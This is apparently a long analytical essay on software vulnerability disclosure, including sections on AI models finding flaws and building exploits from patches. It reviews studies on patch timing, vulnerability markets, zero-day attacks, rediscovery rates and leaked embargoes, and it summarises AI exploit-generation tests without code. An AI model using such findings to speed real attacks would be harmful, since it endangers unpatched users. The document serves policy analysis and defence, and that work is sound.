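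Data on patches would help decide between these explanations. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, found that disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. According to the notes on the 2011 talk, vendors also fixed immediately disclosed flaws sooner.

Later evidence on how quickly organisations install those patches is less encouraging. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations fixed the flaw about 10 days more slowly. Releasing exploit code early is only one form of full disclosure, and the flaws may have differed in other ways. But this form should put the most pressure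 on defenders, and the figures show no sign that they responded faster.

### Flaws that researchers sell

A finder can also sell a flaw to a legitimate buyer. In 2006 and 2007 two programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, paid researchers for flaws, passed them privately to the vendors and used the information to protect their own subscribers. Critics worried about leaks, because a buyer has to send its subscribers signatures to protect them, and an attacker who obtains a signature may be able to work out the flaw. Some economists argued that buyers had a reason to leak flaws themselves, since greater danger for everyone else makes a subscription more valuable.

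Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, looked for signs of this in 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, which came from SecureWorks, the security company where Ramsey worked. Of the 13,249 flaws that entered the national database in those two years, 345 (2.6%) had come through one of the two markets. The researchers had full data, including a matching signature, for 1,252 flaws. Attackers exploited 153 of these, 39 of them within a week of disclosure.

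They again used a Cox model, but with one entry per flaw instead of one per firm-flaw pair. A hazard ratio below 1 means that flaws from the markets had a lower risk of exploitation than other flaws. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Period after disclosure | Flaws exploited | Hazard ratio for market flaws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study | 153 | 0.73 | 0.41 to 1.29 |
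| First month | 74 | 0.45 | 0.18 to 1.16 |
| First week | 39 | 0.27 | 0.06 to 1.21 |

Ransbotham and colleagues conclude that markets don't change whether attackers eventually exploit a flaw but do make exploitation in the first week less likely. They estimate a first-week reduction of nearly three quarters, but the confidence interval runs from almost complete protection to a slight increase in risk, and the result is significant only at the loose 10% level. The standard error is about what one would expect if only about two of the 39 flaws exploited in the first week had come from the markets, and two more would have changed the result considerably. The billions of alerts in the data don't make the estimate more precise, because each flaw has only one disclosure history.

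The evidence on attack volume is firmer. In a regression on 139,347 daily counts for 343 flaws, those disclosed through a market had about 28% fewer alerts than the others (95% interval 8% to 44%), but the whole model explains less than 4% of the variation in alerts.

Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) published the journal version under the same title. They again found fewer attempts to exploit market flaws. They also found that exploitation spread more slowly and was less likely, whereas the 2008 paper had found no clear reduction over the whole period.

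The non-market group in the 2008 paper mixes flaws from Bugtraq, where people often published without warning, with flaws that CERT had coordinated with vendors, so these results don't directly compare full with coordinated disclosure. If coordination alone cut the number of attacks by a quarter, the comparison of full with limited disclosure should also have shown a drop, but it didn't. The lower volume may have more to do with which flaws the markets bought, or with the early protection their subscribers received.

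### Finders choose how to publish

Nobody assigned flaws to full disclosure, coordination or sale at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 2008 paper shows that the flaws that reached markets did differ. Flaws that an attacker could use over a network had less than half the odds of reaching a market of flaws that required access to the machine itself. The odds for mistakes in handling input, the most common kind of flaw, were about a sixth of those for the baseline category. Flaws that could knock a system out of service had more than twice the odds of other flaws.

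Researchers can adjust for differences like these when a database records them. Ransbotham and colleagues adjusted for how hard a flaw was to exploit, what it could damage, what kind of mistake caused it, and whether a patch or a signature existed on the day of disclosure. Their volume regression also adjusts for network access, the need to log in and the calendar month. The tables for the risk of exploitation don't list an adjustment for network access, perhaps because almost every flaw with a network signature is reachable over a network.

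The list omits how many firms ran the software, how skilled the finder was and why the finder chose that route. The last omission may be the most serious. Ransbotham and colleagues observe that attackers were often already exploiting flaws that became public outside the markets, and that security professionals discovered the flaws as a result, so in these cases the attacks caused the disclosure. If a company catches criminals using an unknown flaw and warns everyone that afternoon, the records will show full disclosure followed at once by attacks, and a severity score won't show that the attacks came first. The same problem could make full disclosure in the 2015 study look faster and more dangerous than it is, because the national database doesn't record a finder's reasons.

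Adjusting for patches creates a different problem, because it leaves out much of the benefit that coordination is supposed to bring. The main point of telling the vendor first is to have a patch ready when the flaw becomes public. In the 2008 data, flaws that already had a patch when they became public faced about half the risk of exploitation of flaws without one. Only a third of the flaws disclosed in those two years had a patch by then.

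### An alert needs a signature

In the 2008 paper, signatures have a much larger and clearer effect than markets. A flaw with a signature on the day of disclosure was 5.7 times as likely to show exploitation in the first week as a flaw without one. Ransbotham and colleagues take this as some evidence that attackers learn how to exploit a flaw by studying its signature. But Gascon, Orfila and Blasco point out that a signature can't detect attacks until someone has written, tested, released and deployed it. Attackers may therefore have exploited the other flaws just as early without setting off an alert.

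Disclosure affects how soon security companies have signatures for detecting attacks, so part of the difference in timing could be a difference in detection. Suppose attackers begin to use two flaws five days after each is published. The finder of the first flaw published working exploit code, and the security company had a signature by day 2. The vendor of the second issued a vague notice, and the signature took until day 25. The records would show the first attacks on day 5 and day 25, and full disclosure would seem to have sped them up by twenty days. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports the same caveat about later research involving the Cyentia Institute: published exploit code may help people detect attacks instead of helping attackers carry them out.

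The measured difference in timing could also be too small. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder may warn security companies along with the vendor, so these companies can have a signature ready on the first day. Under full disclosure they get no advance warning, so they miss the earliest attacks.

The adjustment in the 2008 paper only partly deals with this, because it records only whether a signature existed on the day of disclosure. Flaws that got a signature on day 2 and flaws that got one on day 60 both count as having had none. SecureWorks checked that the signatures and devices in the final analysis had no major abnormal adjustments. This makes sudden jumps from retuning less likely, but it doesn't recover attacks from before a signature existed. Arora and colleagues could search their honeypot recordings again with newer signatures, but researchers can't do that with a database of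 alerts.

A vendor may work on a privately reported flaw for months, and a criminal who finds the same flaw before it is made public can use it with little chance of setting off an alert. The 2015 study measures the risk of a first attack from the day the flaw was reported publicly, so its comparison leaves out any earlier break-ins, which would count against telling the vendor first.

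## Does keeping a flaw secret keep attackers away?

If no attacker knows about a flaw, publishing it can only add attacks, at least until an attacker would have found it anyway. If attackers are already using the flaw, publishing it also warns their victims. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what attackers would have known without it.

### Eighteen flaws that attackers used in secret

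Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched a log kept by the antivirus company Symantec. The log recorded every program file, harmless or not, that consenting customers downloaded. From February 2008 the log covered about 300 million different files on 11 million computers.

The two researchers started from published flaws in Windows software and looked up which viruses Symantec had linked to each one. They used reports from Symantec's antivirus products to find the exact files detected under each virus's name. They identified each file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and searched the download log for the hash's earliest appearance. They counted a flaw as a zero-day if anyone had downloaded one of the linked files before the flaw was disclosed.

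Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously reported as zero-days. Attackers had used them in secret for between 19 days and 30 months. The paper gives an average of 312 days, but the dates it lists for each flaw give an average of 360. These are minimum figures, because the log can't show attacks from before it began.

Most of the attacks before disclosure hit very few computers. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the counts add up to only 236 computers out of 11 million. Attacks using the other three reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million computers.

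The two largest figures are hard to believe. An unknown attack would have had to reach one in seven of the computers in the study without anyone noticing. The method counts every file detected under a worm's name as an attack on the flaw. But worms often spread in several ways, and their authors add new exploits to old worms, so an early copy may not have used the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras attribute about 370,000 of the early infections to Conficker, a worm that security companies first noticed in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had announced the flaw.

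The method also missed most of the known zero-days. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports that Symantec's analysts had reported 43 for the same four years. (The 2012 article says 31, but its yearly figures add up to 43.) Only seven of the 18 flaws the method found were already known as zero-days. The download log covered only program files, so it missed attacks hidden in documents and web pages. It also missed malware that changes its contents with every copy.

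### Why five orders of magnitude is not a count of victims

After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The upper figure, given as "five orders of magnitude" in the article's summary, is probably the best-known number in this literature. But before disclosure, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of files that they could later identify as malicious, whereas afterwards they counted detections by antivirus programs, which by then had signatures for the attack. The starting numbers were also so small that a modest campaign would produce an enormous ratio. If one computer was attacked in the months before an announcement and 5,000 in the months after it, attacks rose by a factor of 5,000, but 5,000 computers is still a small number for a worldwide campaign.

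The number of malware variants rose even more consistently, by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Each distinct file counts as a variant, and criminals use tools that repack the same program into thousands of slightly different files to get past antivirus software, so the number of variants can rise without any increase in victims. The two were only loosely connected before disclosure, when a single file exploiting a Microsoft Excel flaw reached 20,000 computers, while 127 files exploiting a Microsoft Paint flaw reached only 102. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repacking alone could explain such a large increase, and think that other criminals were also copying proven exploits into their own malware. That seems likely, but we still wouldn't know how many people were harmed, because an antivirus program that detects a file has often blocked it.

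Some of the rise may come from the original attackers. An attacker who expects a flaw to become public soon has good reason to use it widely while it still works. Bilge and Dumitras mention the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which the attackers sent their exploit file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed.

It's still very plausible that attacks increase after disclosure, since dozens of groups can use a public flaw and only a few can use a secret one. But this study included only flaws that someone had already attacked in secret. If 1,000 flaws become public in a year and attackers were already using ten of them, its finding applies only to those ten. A researcher who has just found a new flaw usually wants to know about the other 990, and especially how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw.

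### The case for leaving flaws alone

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued that this likelihood might be too small to justify looking for flaws at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compares the cost of announcing a flaw with the cost of saying nothing. Announcing it, even with a patch, leads to attacks on people who don't install the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder stays silent and no criminal ever finds the flaw, there is no cost. If a criminal does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, which cost C_priv, and then the flaw comes to light and the public wave follows anyway. With p as the chance that a criminal finds the flaw, announcing it is better only if

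p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose secret attacks would cause 300 break-ins, and 100 more would follow once the flaw became public. Keeping the flaw secret would then lead to 400 break-ins if a criminal found it and none otherwise, while announcing it would lead to 100 either way. Announcing is therefore better if p, the probability that a criminal finds the flaw, is above 25%. If the secret attacks would cause only 20 break-ins, p has to be above 83%.

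Rescorla had no direct data on p and estimated it from the pace of discovery. If a program has so few flaws that two people searching it will often find the same one, discoveries in any one version should slow down as the flaws run out. A steady pace would suggest that the supply is practically endless and such overlaps are rare. Rescorla examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear slowdown in any. Among 1,391 flaws grouped by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline in the pace of discovery.

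The reading most favourable to disclosure was that finders would eventually discover every flaw, with half of those remaining turning up about every two and a half years. Even then, Rescorla thought disclosure was hardly worthwhile, because silence would postpone the attacks by about four years on average, and economists count a future cost as smaller than a present one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the postponed attacks count for 89% of their full cost, so announcing the flaw is better only if the period of secrecy would increase the total damage by at least 12%. Rescorla considered that unlikely, partly because of an estimate that secret flaws leaked out after about a month.

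Bilge and Dumitras later found that attackers used flaws in secret for about ten times as long. This weakens Rescorla's argument, but less than the longer period suggests, because so few computers were attacked during those months. Whether the secret phase adds 12% to the damage depends on who owned those computers.

The argument also assumes that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a cryptography mailing list that, in his experience, the flaws he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that more study was needed to know how often this happens.

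### How often do two people find the same flaw?

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) gave a first answer. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders with discovering 182 flaws. Ozment checked public reports and wrote to the finders to learn who had worked together. For 14 of the flaws (7.7%), two or three people had independently found the same flaw while Microsoft was still preparing a patch.

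Ozment thought this happened because finders use similar tools and concentrate on the parts of a program that matter most for security. When someone discovers a new kind of mistake, others look for more examples of it. Between August and October 2004, for instance, people published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images.

Under Rescorla's formula, a 7.7% chance of rediscovery would justify an announcement only if secret attacks would do 12 times as much damage as public ones. But Ozment's figure covers only the time Microsoft spent on each patch, which ranged from six weeks to two years, and only people who reported the flaw to Microsoft. The chance that anyone else ever finds a flaw must be higher. Ozment's result therefore refutes the idea that rediscovery is negligible, but it doesn't show that disclosure does more good than harm.

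Two larger studies appeared in 2017. The question had become urgent for governments, which keep some flaws secret to use them to break into other people's systems. This secrecy puts the public at little risk if criminals rarely find the same flaws. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* cites WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive attacks from 2017, as reminders that criminals can exploit the same flaws the US government uses.

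*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined a private collection, spanning 14 years, of more than 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when their owners found them. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of secret flaws. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, but a quarter stayed secret for no more than a year and a half.

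In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in four widely used programs. Of these flaws, 12.7% had been found by at least two parties.

| Study | Flaws examined | Found by someone else | Period in which a second finder would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | 7.7% | while Microsoft prepared the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | over 200 secret exploits | 5.7% | one year |
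| Herr and colleagues: Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | first report until public notice |
| Herr and colleagues: Firefox | not listed here | 14% | first report until public notice |
| Herr and colleagues: Android | 352 | 21.9% | first report until public notice |
| Herr and colleagues: OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | first report until public notice |

The two 2017 studies differ more than their one-year figures suggest, because vendors usually fix a serious flaw in less than a year. The RAND figure is below 1% over 90 days, but in Chrome and Android more than 60% of all rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

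Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of flaw. Google and Mozilla pay for reports of flaws in their browsers, so many people search the same code with similar tools. Herr and colleagues also count Google's own automatic testing system as a finder if an outsider reported the same flaw. The RAND exploits came from specialists who wanted flaws that would last, so they had reason to avoid those that a standard testing tool could find.

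The studies also relied on different evidence of rediscovery. Vendors record private reports, so Herr and colleagues could count a second finder who never published anything. Ablon and Bogart could count one only if the flaw became public, so they would have missed a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept quiet about it. Their 5.7% is therefore a minimum for the overlap between a government's stock of flaws and its rivals' stocks, which is what governments care about most.

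The rates also depend on which duplicates are counted. The original version of *Taking Stock* gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox because it included duplicates that Google's testing system generated by itself and repeat reports from the same person.

No study has measured how often criminals find the same flaws as researchers, because criminals don't report what they find. Herr and colleagues cite one small sample from a real government stockpile. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, the tools relied on five serious flaws, one of which someone else had already used in attacks. That is a rate of 20%, but with only five flaws, one case more or fewer would change it to 40% or zero.

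If outsiders find 5.7% of a set of secret flaws each year, they will have found about a third of them after seven years. Someone who keeps a flaw secret to protect people has to do so for as long as anyone uses the software.

### AI tools and crowds of finders

All these estimates come from a time when people found flaws largely by hand or with tools that needed expert attention. Language models may have raised the rate of rediscovery considerably. In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. The Decoder also relays an account from someone whose job is sorting such reports, who says that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asks how many others find such flaws and don't report them.

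This story concerns one flaw, chosen because it was striking, so it can't show how often different people find the same flaw. Many people might also have found a flaw that makes a shop give its goods away without using AI. To compare the present with 2017, someone would have to repeat the count of duplicates in Chrome or Android for 2026. Still, the mechanism is the one Ozment described, because thousands of people putting similar questions to the same few models are using more similar tools than earlier finders did.

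AI tools can also expose flaws that seemed safely hidden for years. In late April 2026, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of almost any Linux system released since 2017. The team found it with an AI scan that took about an hour. As far as anyone knows, no one had found it in the previous nine years. Within days of publication, Iranian attackers were using it to take over servers.

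### Probing before the announcement

If attackers often find flaws before the public hears of them, their activity might show up as unusual traffic. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, looked for such traffic over 103 days, from mid-December 2025 to late March 2026. It recorded surges aimed at products from 18 makers of routers, firewalls and similar equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a new disclosure from the same maker followed about half of the surges within three weeks, and nearly two thirds within six weeks. The median gap was 11 days.

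GreyNoise, which sells this kind of information, presents the surges as an early warning. Attackers may have found the flaws first, or heard about them from someone who knew. But large makers of network equipment disclose flaws often. A company that disclosed one a month on average, at random times, would have about a 50% chance of disclosing one in the three weeks after any given day, whether or not attackers knew anything. Those disclosures would be spread fairly evenly over the three weeks, so the typical gap between a surge and a disclosure would be ten or eleven days. The reported figures don't show how often the same companies disclosed flaws after quiet periods, so they can't rule out coincidence.

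The breakdown by type of activity makes coincidence look more likely. Disclosures followed 57% of the 42 surges in scanning and 56% of the 18 surges in password guessing, which doesn't require an unknown flaw. They followed only 42% of the surges in attempts to run code on the devices, the activity closest to real exploitation, although there were just 12 of those surges.

A surge before a disclosure may have other explanations. The surge may prompt the disclosure, if a customer notices an attack and the maker investigates. Researchers may scan the internet to count the devices a flaw affects before they announce it. Attackers may be exploiting an older flaw in the same product while the maker prepares to announce a new one.

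Individual cases are more convincing than the averages. GreyNoise saw activity against a severe Cisco flaw 39 days before Cisco disclosed it. Traffic surged five times in the last 18 days before disclosure, with fewer and fewer addresses making more and more connections, as would be expected if a small group had moved from searching for targets to attacking them. If the traffic contained an exploit for that flaw, somebody knew about the flaw early, but the case is much weaker if the traffic was only aimed at the same kind of device.

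### Secrets shared among a few

An embargo becomes riskier as more people learn the secret. If a vendor tells 60 companies and each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 45%. But an attack during an embargo doesn't prove that someone leaked, because an outsider may have found the flaw independently.

The Dirty Frag embargo seems to have failed because of such outsiders, and nobody has shown a leak from the Linux distributors. The outsiders may not have been wholly independent, because Copy Fail had become public a week earlier and could have prompted many people to examine related parts of Linux. If so, the disclosure of Copy Fail shortened the time that Dirty Frag stayed secret. Microsoft confirmed that attackers were exploiting Dirty Frag within 24 hours.

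A leak was suspected in the 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but later said that it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws the day before. It attributed attacks to groups based in China. Under its Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws before it releases patches, so that they can prepare defences. In July, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether someone in the programme had leaked the details.

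The timing fits a leak, but it also fits other explanations. Anyone who followed the contest knew that SharePoint could be broken into, and a skilled group had nearly two months to work out how. A leak would explain only the earliest attempts. The much larger wave of break-ins came about ten days after the patches, which turned out to be incomplete, and by then attackers could study the patches. In August 2025, as a precaution, Microsoft stopped sending sample exploit code to programme members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, but this doesn't establish that a member had leaked.

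Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Few vendors can write and distribute a patch in two days, so the state usually learns of a flaw while it can still be exploited. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

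The rule and its two-day limit are public record, but the claim that Chinese intelligence uses the reports to attack foreign systems is an inference. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks by groups in China "likely" reflected the rule's first full year. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because those groups were also becoming more skilled and defenders were getting better at catching them. Testing the inference would require finding flaws that attackers used after a company had reported them to the ministry and before anyone else could have known, but neither the ministry nor the companies publish the dates of those reports.

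## What do attackers learn from an announcement, a patch or published exploit code?

To use a flaw, an attacker has to know which program to look in, find the faulty code, work out how to trigger it, and turn that into an attack that works reliably on other people's machines. Each kind of disclosure helps with some of these steps. News that a flaw exists names the program. A short advisory adds the affected versions and the kind of mistake. A patch shows which lines the vendor changed, and a technical write-up explains how to trigger the flaw. Published exploit code can leave the attacker with little to do except choose targets. Most of the studies above record only the day a flaw became public, which could be the day any of these kinds of information was released.

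### A notice without details

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing flaws about a week after reporting them to the vendor. Willis explains that each notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The notices are mainly for companies that build on other people's code, such as a phone maker whose supplier is preparing a fix for a graphics driver. The phone maker can learn from the notice that it should ask for the fix. Outsiders can also use the notices to track how long a fix takes to reach users.

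Willis expected the notices to draw attention to unfixed flaws without helping attackers, because they contain nothing that would materially help anyone find those flaws. Project Zero had already argued that announcing a newly reported flaw, for example in Android's media server, gives attackers nothing useful because all complex software has flaws.

Each notice is vague, but together they reveal more. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026), the public list of these notices, showed 44 open reports on 3 November 2026. For 25 of them, it named the product only as Apple's "Image Codecs", the software that decodes pictures. Project Zero had sent Apple 22 reports about this software between 25 and 28 August, and 14 of those flaws were still open on 3 November. Readers of the list could see that a skilled team had just found many flaws in one part of Apple's software, and they had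 about two months to look there too, though attackers may well have been looking there already.

The 2026 list doesn't yet show whether the notices helped fixes reach users sooner. By the same date, vendors had closed 57 of the reports on it. For 11 of these, the list gives the day of the fix as the date it first protected a user's device. For the other 46, that date is "Unknown".

The case against early notices grew stronger in August 2026. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of its nature, well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison relays Madhavapeddy's point that discovery at this speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes. Schneier (2026) quotes both Madhavapeddy's account and Willison's comment in *AIs Compress Exploit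 Timeline*.

One successful search doesn't show how often a hint is enough to find a flaw. Madhavapeddy is an expert, and even a rough idea of what a flaw is about is more than Project Zero's notices reveal. The agents might also have found the flaw without a hint.

The value of a hint depends on how much time or money a search takes. Suppose a program has 400 parts, and an expert takes a month to search each one. A hint that names the right part still leaves a month of work, so few attackers will bother. If an AI agent can search a part for $50, the hint cuts the bill from $20,000 to $50, and many more people can afford to act on it. But if the price falls to 50 cents a part, anyone can search the whole program for $200 without waiting for a hint. Cheaper AI could therefore make early notices more dangerous at first and less dangerous later.

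### Twenty-three hours of leaks

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, went through almost every degree of disclosure within a day. Researchers at the security firm Calif had found them by August, partly with AI tools, and the PHP project planned to release a patch on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's timeline of what went wrong. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon and the network company Cloudflare on the attacks they saw.

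| Time (UTC) | What came out | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Nothing public | One attempt on an Amazon honeypot |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers | |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | A video of a working exploit, posted by mistake | |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest exploit code Amazon identified that day | |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Fixed software from one distributor, over six hours early | Thousands of attempts in the ten hours before 14:00 |
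| 21 October, 14:00 | The official patch and advisory | Tens of thousands in 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, then millions |

When critical PHP flaws leaked before a scheduled patch, the first leak gave attackers very little. It was a forum post that listed the CVE numbers and claimed that the flaws affected versions back to PHP 5 and let an attacker take over a server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Hours later, a researcher posted what appeared to be full details and two pieces of exploit code, although iTnews could not confirm that the code worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026).

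The attempt on 17 October shows that at least one attacker probably knew about the flaws before the rumour, so the exploit that appeared about eleven hours after the rumour may not have been developed from it. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker knew. The attacker may have heard about the flaws from someone involved or found them independently, as OpenAI and the security company Wiz both did with AI tools after Calif. The video and the early software also gave attackers more to work with than the forum post did.

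The official release had a clearer effect. The rate of attempts rose at least thirteenfold, from under 1,000 an hour (fewer than 10,000 in ten hours) to over 13,000 an hour (at least 10,000 in 45 minutes). Even so, the PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation when WIRED reported on the case three days later, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

Defenders also used the leak. Cloudflare switched on firewall rules about nine hours before the release, and the EU's computer emergency team told organisations that couldn't patch at once to consider taking their sites off the public internet. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. An early warning without a patch can therefore protect people, but mainly by leading them to go without the service for a while.

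### A short advisory

Administrators read an advisory to learn which versions to replace and how urgently, but attackers also learn from it which versions to look for and what kind of mistake to expect. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, observes that most security vendors start writing detection signatures when a CVE is published, which is also when most attackers start exploiting the flaw.

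Pauley and colleagues found a similar pattern in their cloud data. Only 8 of their 63 flaws had a detection rule from the network company Cisco before the flaw became public, and Cisco's own affiliates had discovered five of those. Many other rules arrived within ten days of publication. The researchers calculated that if every rule Cisco released within 30 days of publication had come out on the day itself, the share of flaws with a rule in place before the first recorded attack would have risen from just over half to 65%. A few days' private warning to the people who write such rules could therefore have offset much of what attackers gain from an advisory.

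The first tests of language models on disclosed flaws, in 2024, suggested that even a short description of a flaw could greatly help a model exploit it. Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent based on GPT-4 fifteen known flaws to exploit. It succeeded on 13 when given the CVE descriptions, but on only one without them. Later that year, AI tools also began to find flaws without an advisory. SD Times' *Google researchers successfully found a zero-day vulnerability using LLM assisted vulnerability detection* reports that a Google team's agent found an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite. The team believed this was the first public case of its kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it had reached an official release.

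Some advisories also predict whether attackers will manage to exploit a flaw, and administrators can use these predictions to decide what to patch first. The predictions may not hold for attackers who use AI. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that Anthropic tested its models on a set of recent Windows flaws, including 14 for which Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely". Anthropic's model showed how to trigger most of the flaws in the set within hours.

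### Comparing the patch with the old version

A patch is the only form of disclosure that fixes the flaw, but it also shows where the mistake was. Attackers compare the new version with the old one to see what changed. This is easiest with open-source software, but they can also do it with programs that vendors ship only in compiled form.

In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built a system that automatically produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from their patches, often within minutes. It worked only on certain kinds of mistake, and most flaws still required an expert. In 2020 the security company Mandiant examined 25 flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, and 16 of them had taken a month or longer to exploit. Arora and colleagues reported a faster average of 16 days for flaws announced with a patch, and 40 days for flaws announced without one, but their averages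 were weak evidence.

In 2026 Himanshu Anand, the analyst who reported the free-shopping flaw, asked a language model to help him build an exploit from the changes in several security patches for React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The Decoder reports that this took 30 minutes, whereas experienced people used to need days. Anand is a skilled attacker whose team has reached the finals of a leading hacking contest, so this case doesn't show what a novice could do.

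In a larger test in June 2026, Anthropic gave its models 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, and 21 for the core of Windows. Researchers chose flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended so that the models couldn't recall a published exploit. The models had Firefox's source code, but for Windows they had only compiled files, Microsoft's advisories and a list of changed functions. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* gives results for several models, two of which are included here.

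| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox flaws turned into working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows flaws turned into full control of the machine | 8 | 0 |

Triggering a flaw means making the program fail in a way that proves the model has understood the mistake. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered its first Firefox flaw in 12 minutes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that it triggered the first Windows flaw in 31 minutes. It triggered all 18 Windows flaws in under six hours for about $2,200. Opus 4.5, an older model, triggered only two of the Firefox flaws, so the skill improved quickly from one generation to the next.

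The Firefox result matters most for disclosure policy because Mozilla's patches become public before users receive them. An attacker who started work when the patches appeared would have had the first working exploit within an hour, 18 days before the fixed version of Firefox came out. Users can't close that gap by installing updates faster, because the update hasn't been released yet.

Anthropic sells these models and tested them itself. It points out that a real campaign has other steps, such as finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Attackers often need more than one flaw to compromise a browser. But the results show that writing exploits no longer has to be the slow part of an attack.

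### Explaining the flaw

A technical write-up saves attackers the time it would take to study the patch, and Project Zero has changed its policy as its view of how long that takes has changed. Its researchers have long held that attackers quickly reconstruct the details from a patch even when the vendor withholds them, while few defenders have the resources to do the same analysis. A write-up lets defenders check that the fix works, look for similar mistakes elsewhere and decide which updates are urgent.

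In 2021 the team nevertheless agreed to hold back details for 30 days after a fix. Willis called this a slight step backwards for the rapid release of information, made partly because heated arguments over write-ups and exploit code were hindering work with vendors. The evidence at the time favoured the delay, because organisations took so long to install updates. For that reason, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, whose study of flaws from 2017 to 2020 came up earlier, welcomed the extra 30 days and hoped other researchers would do the same. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Project Zero had concluded that the wait could itself put users at risk by giving them a false sense of secrecy.

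Attackers don't always learn from a patch at the same time. Log4Shell, a flaw in a component called Log4j that a vast number of programs use, became public in late 2021. Pauley and colleagues cite reports of small attacks soon after the proposed fix appeared on the project's public website, but mass scanning began only after the official disclosure. In the following days attackers devised new variants that got past the first detection rules. A few people evidently could learn enough from the code change, while the rest waited for an explanation. Language models may now let many more people do what those few did.

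*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how extra information affects AI at both attack and repair. The tasks used five pieces of software with flaws for which no solution was public. Each task had two versions. An agent received basic instructions in both, and in one it also received hints about where in the source code to look, which is roughly what a patch reveals. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

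Across several AI systems, the hints raised repair scores in three of the five pieces of software, by between 0.11 and 0.19, and made no difference in the other two. A separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared attacks as well:

| Task | Pairs compared | Better with hints | Worse | Same | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | +0.11 |
| Attack | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.10 |

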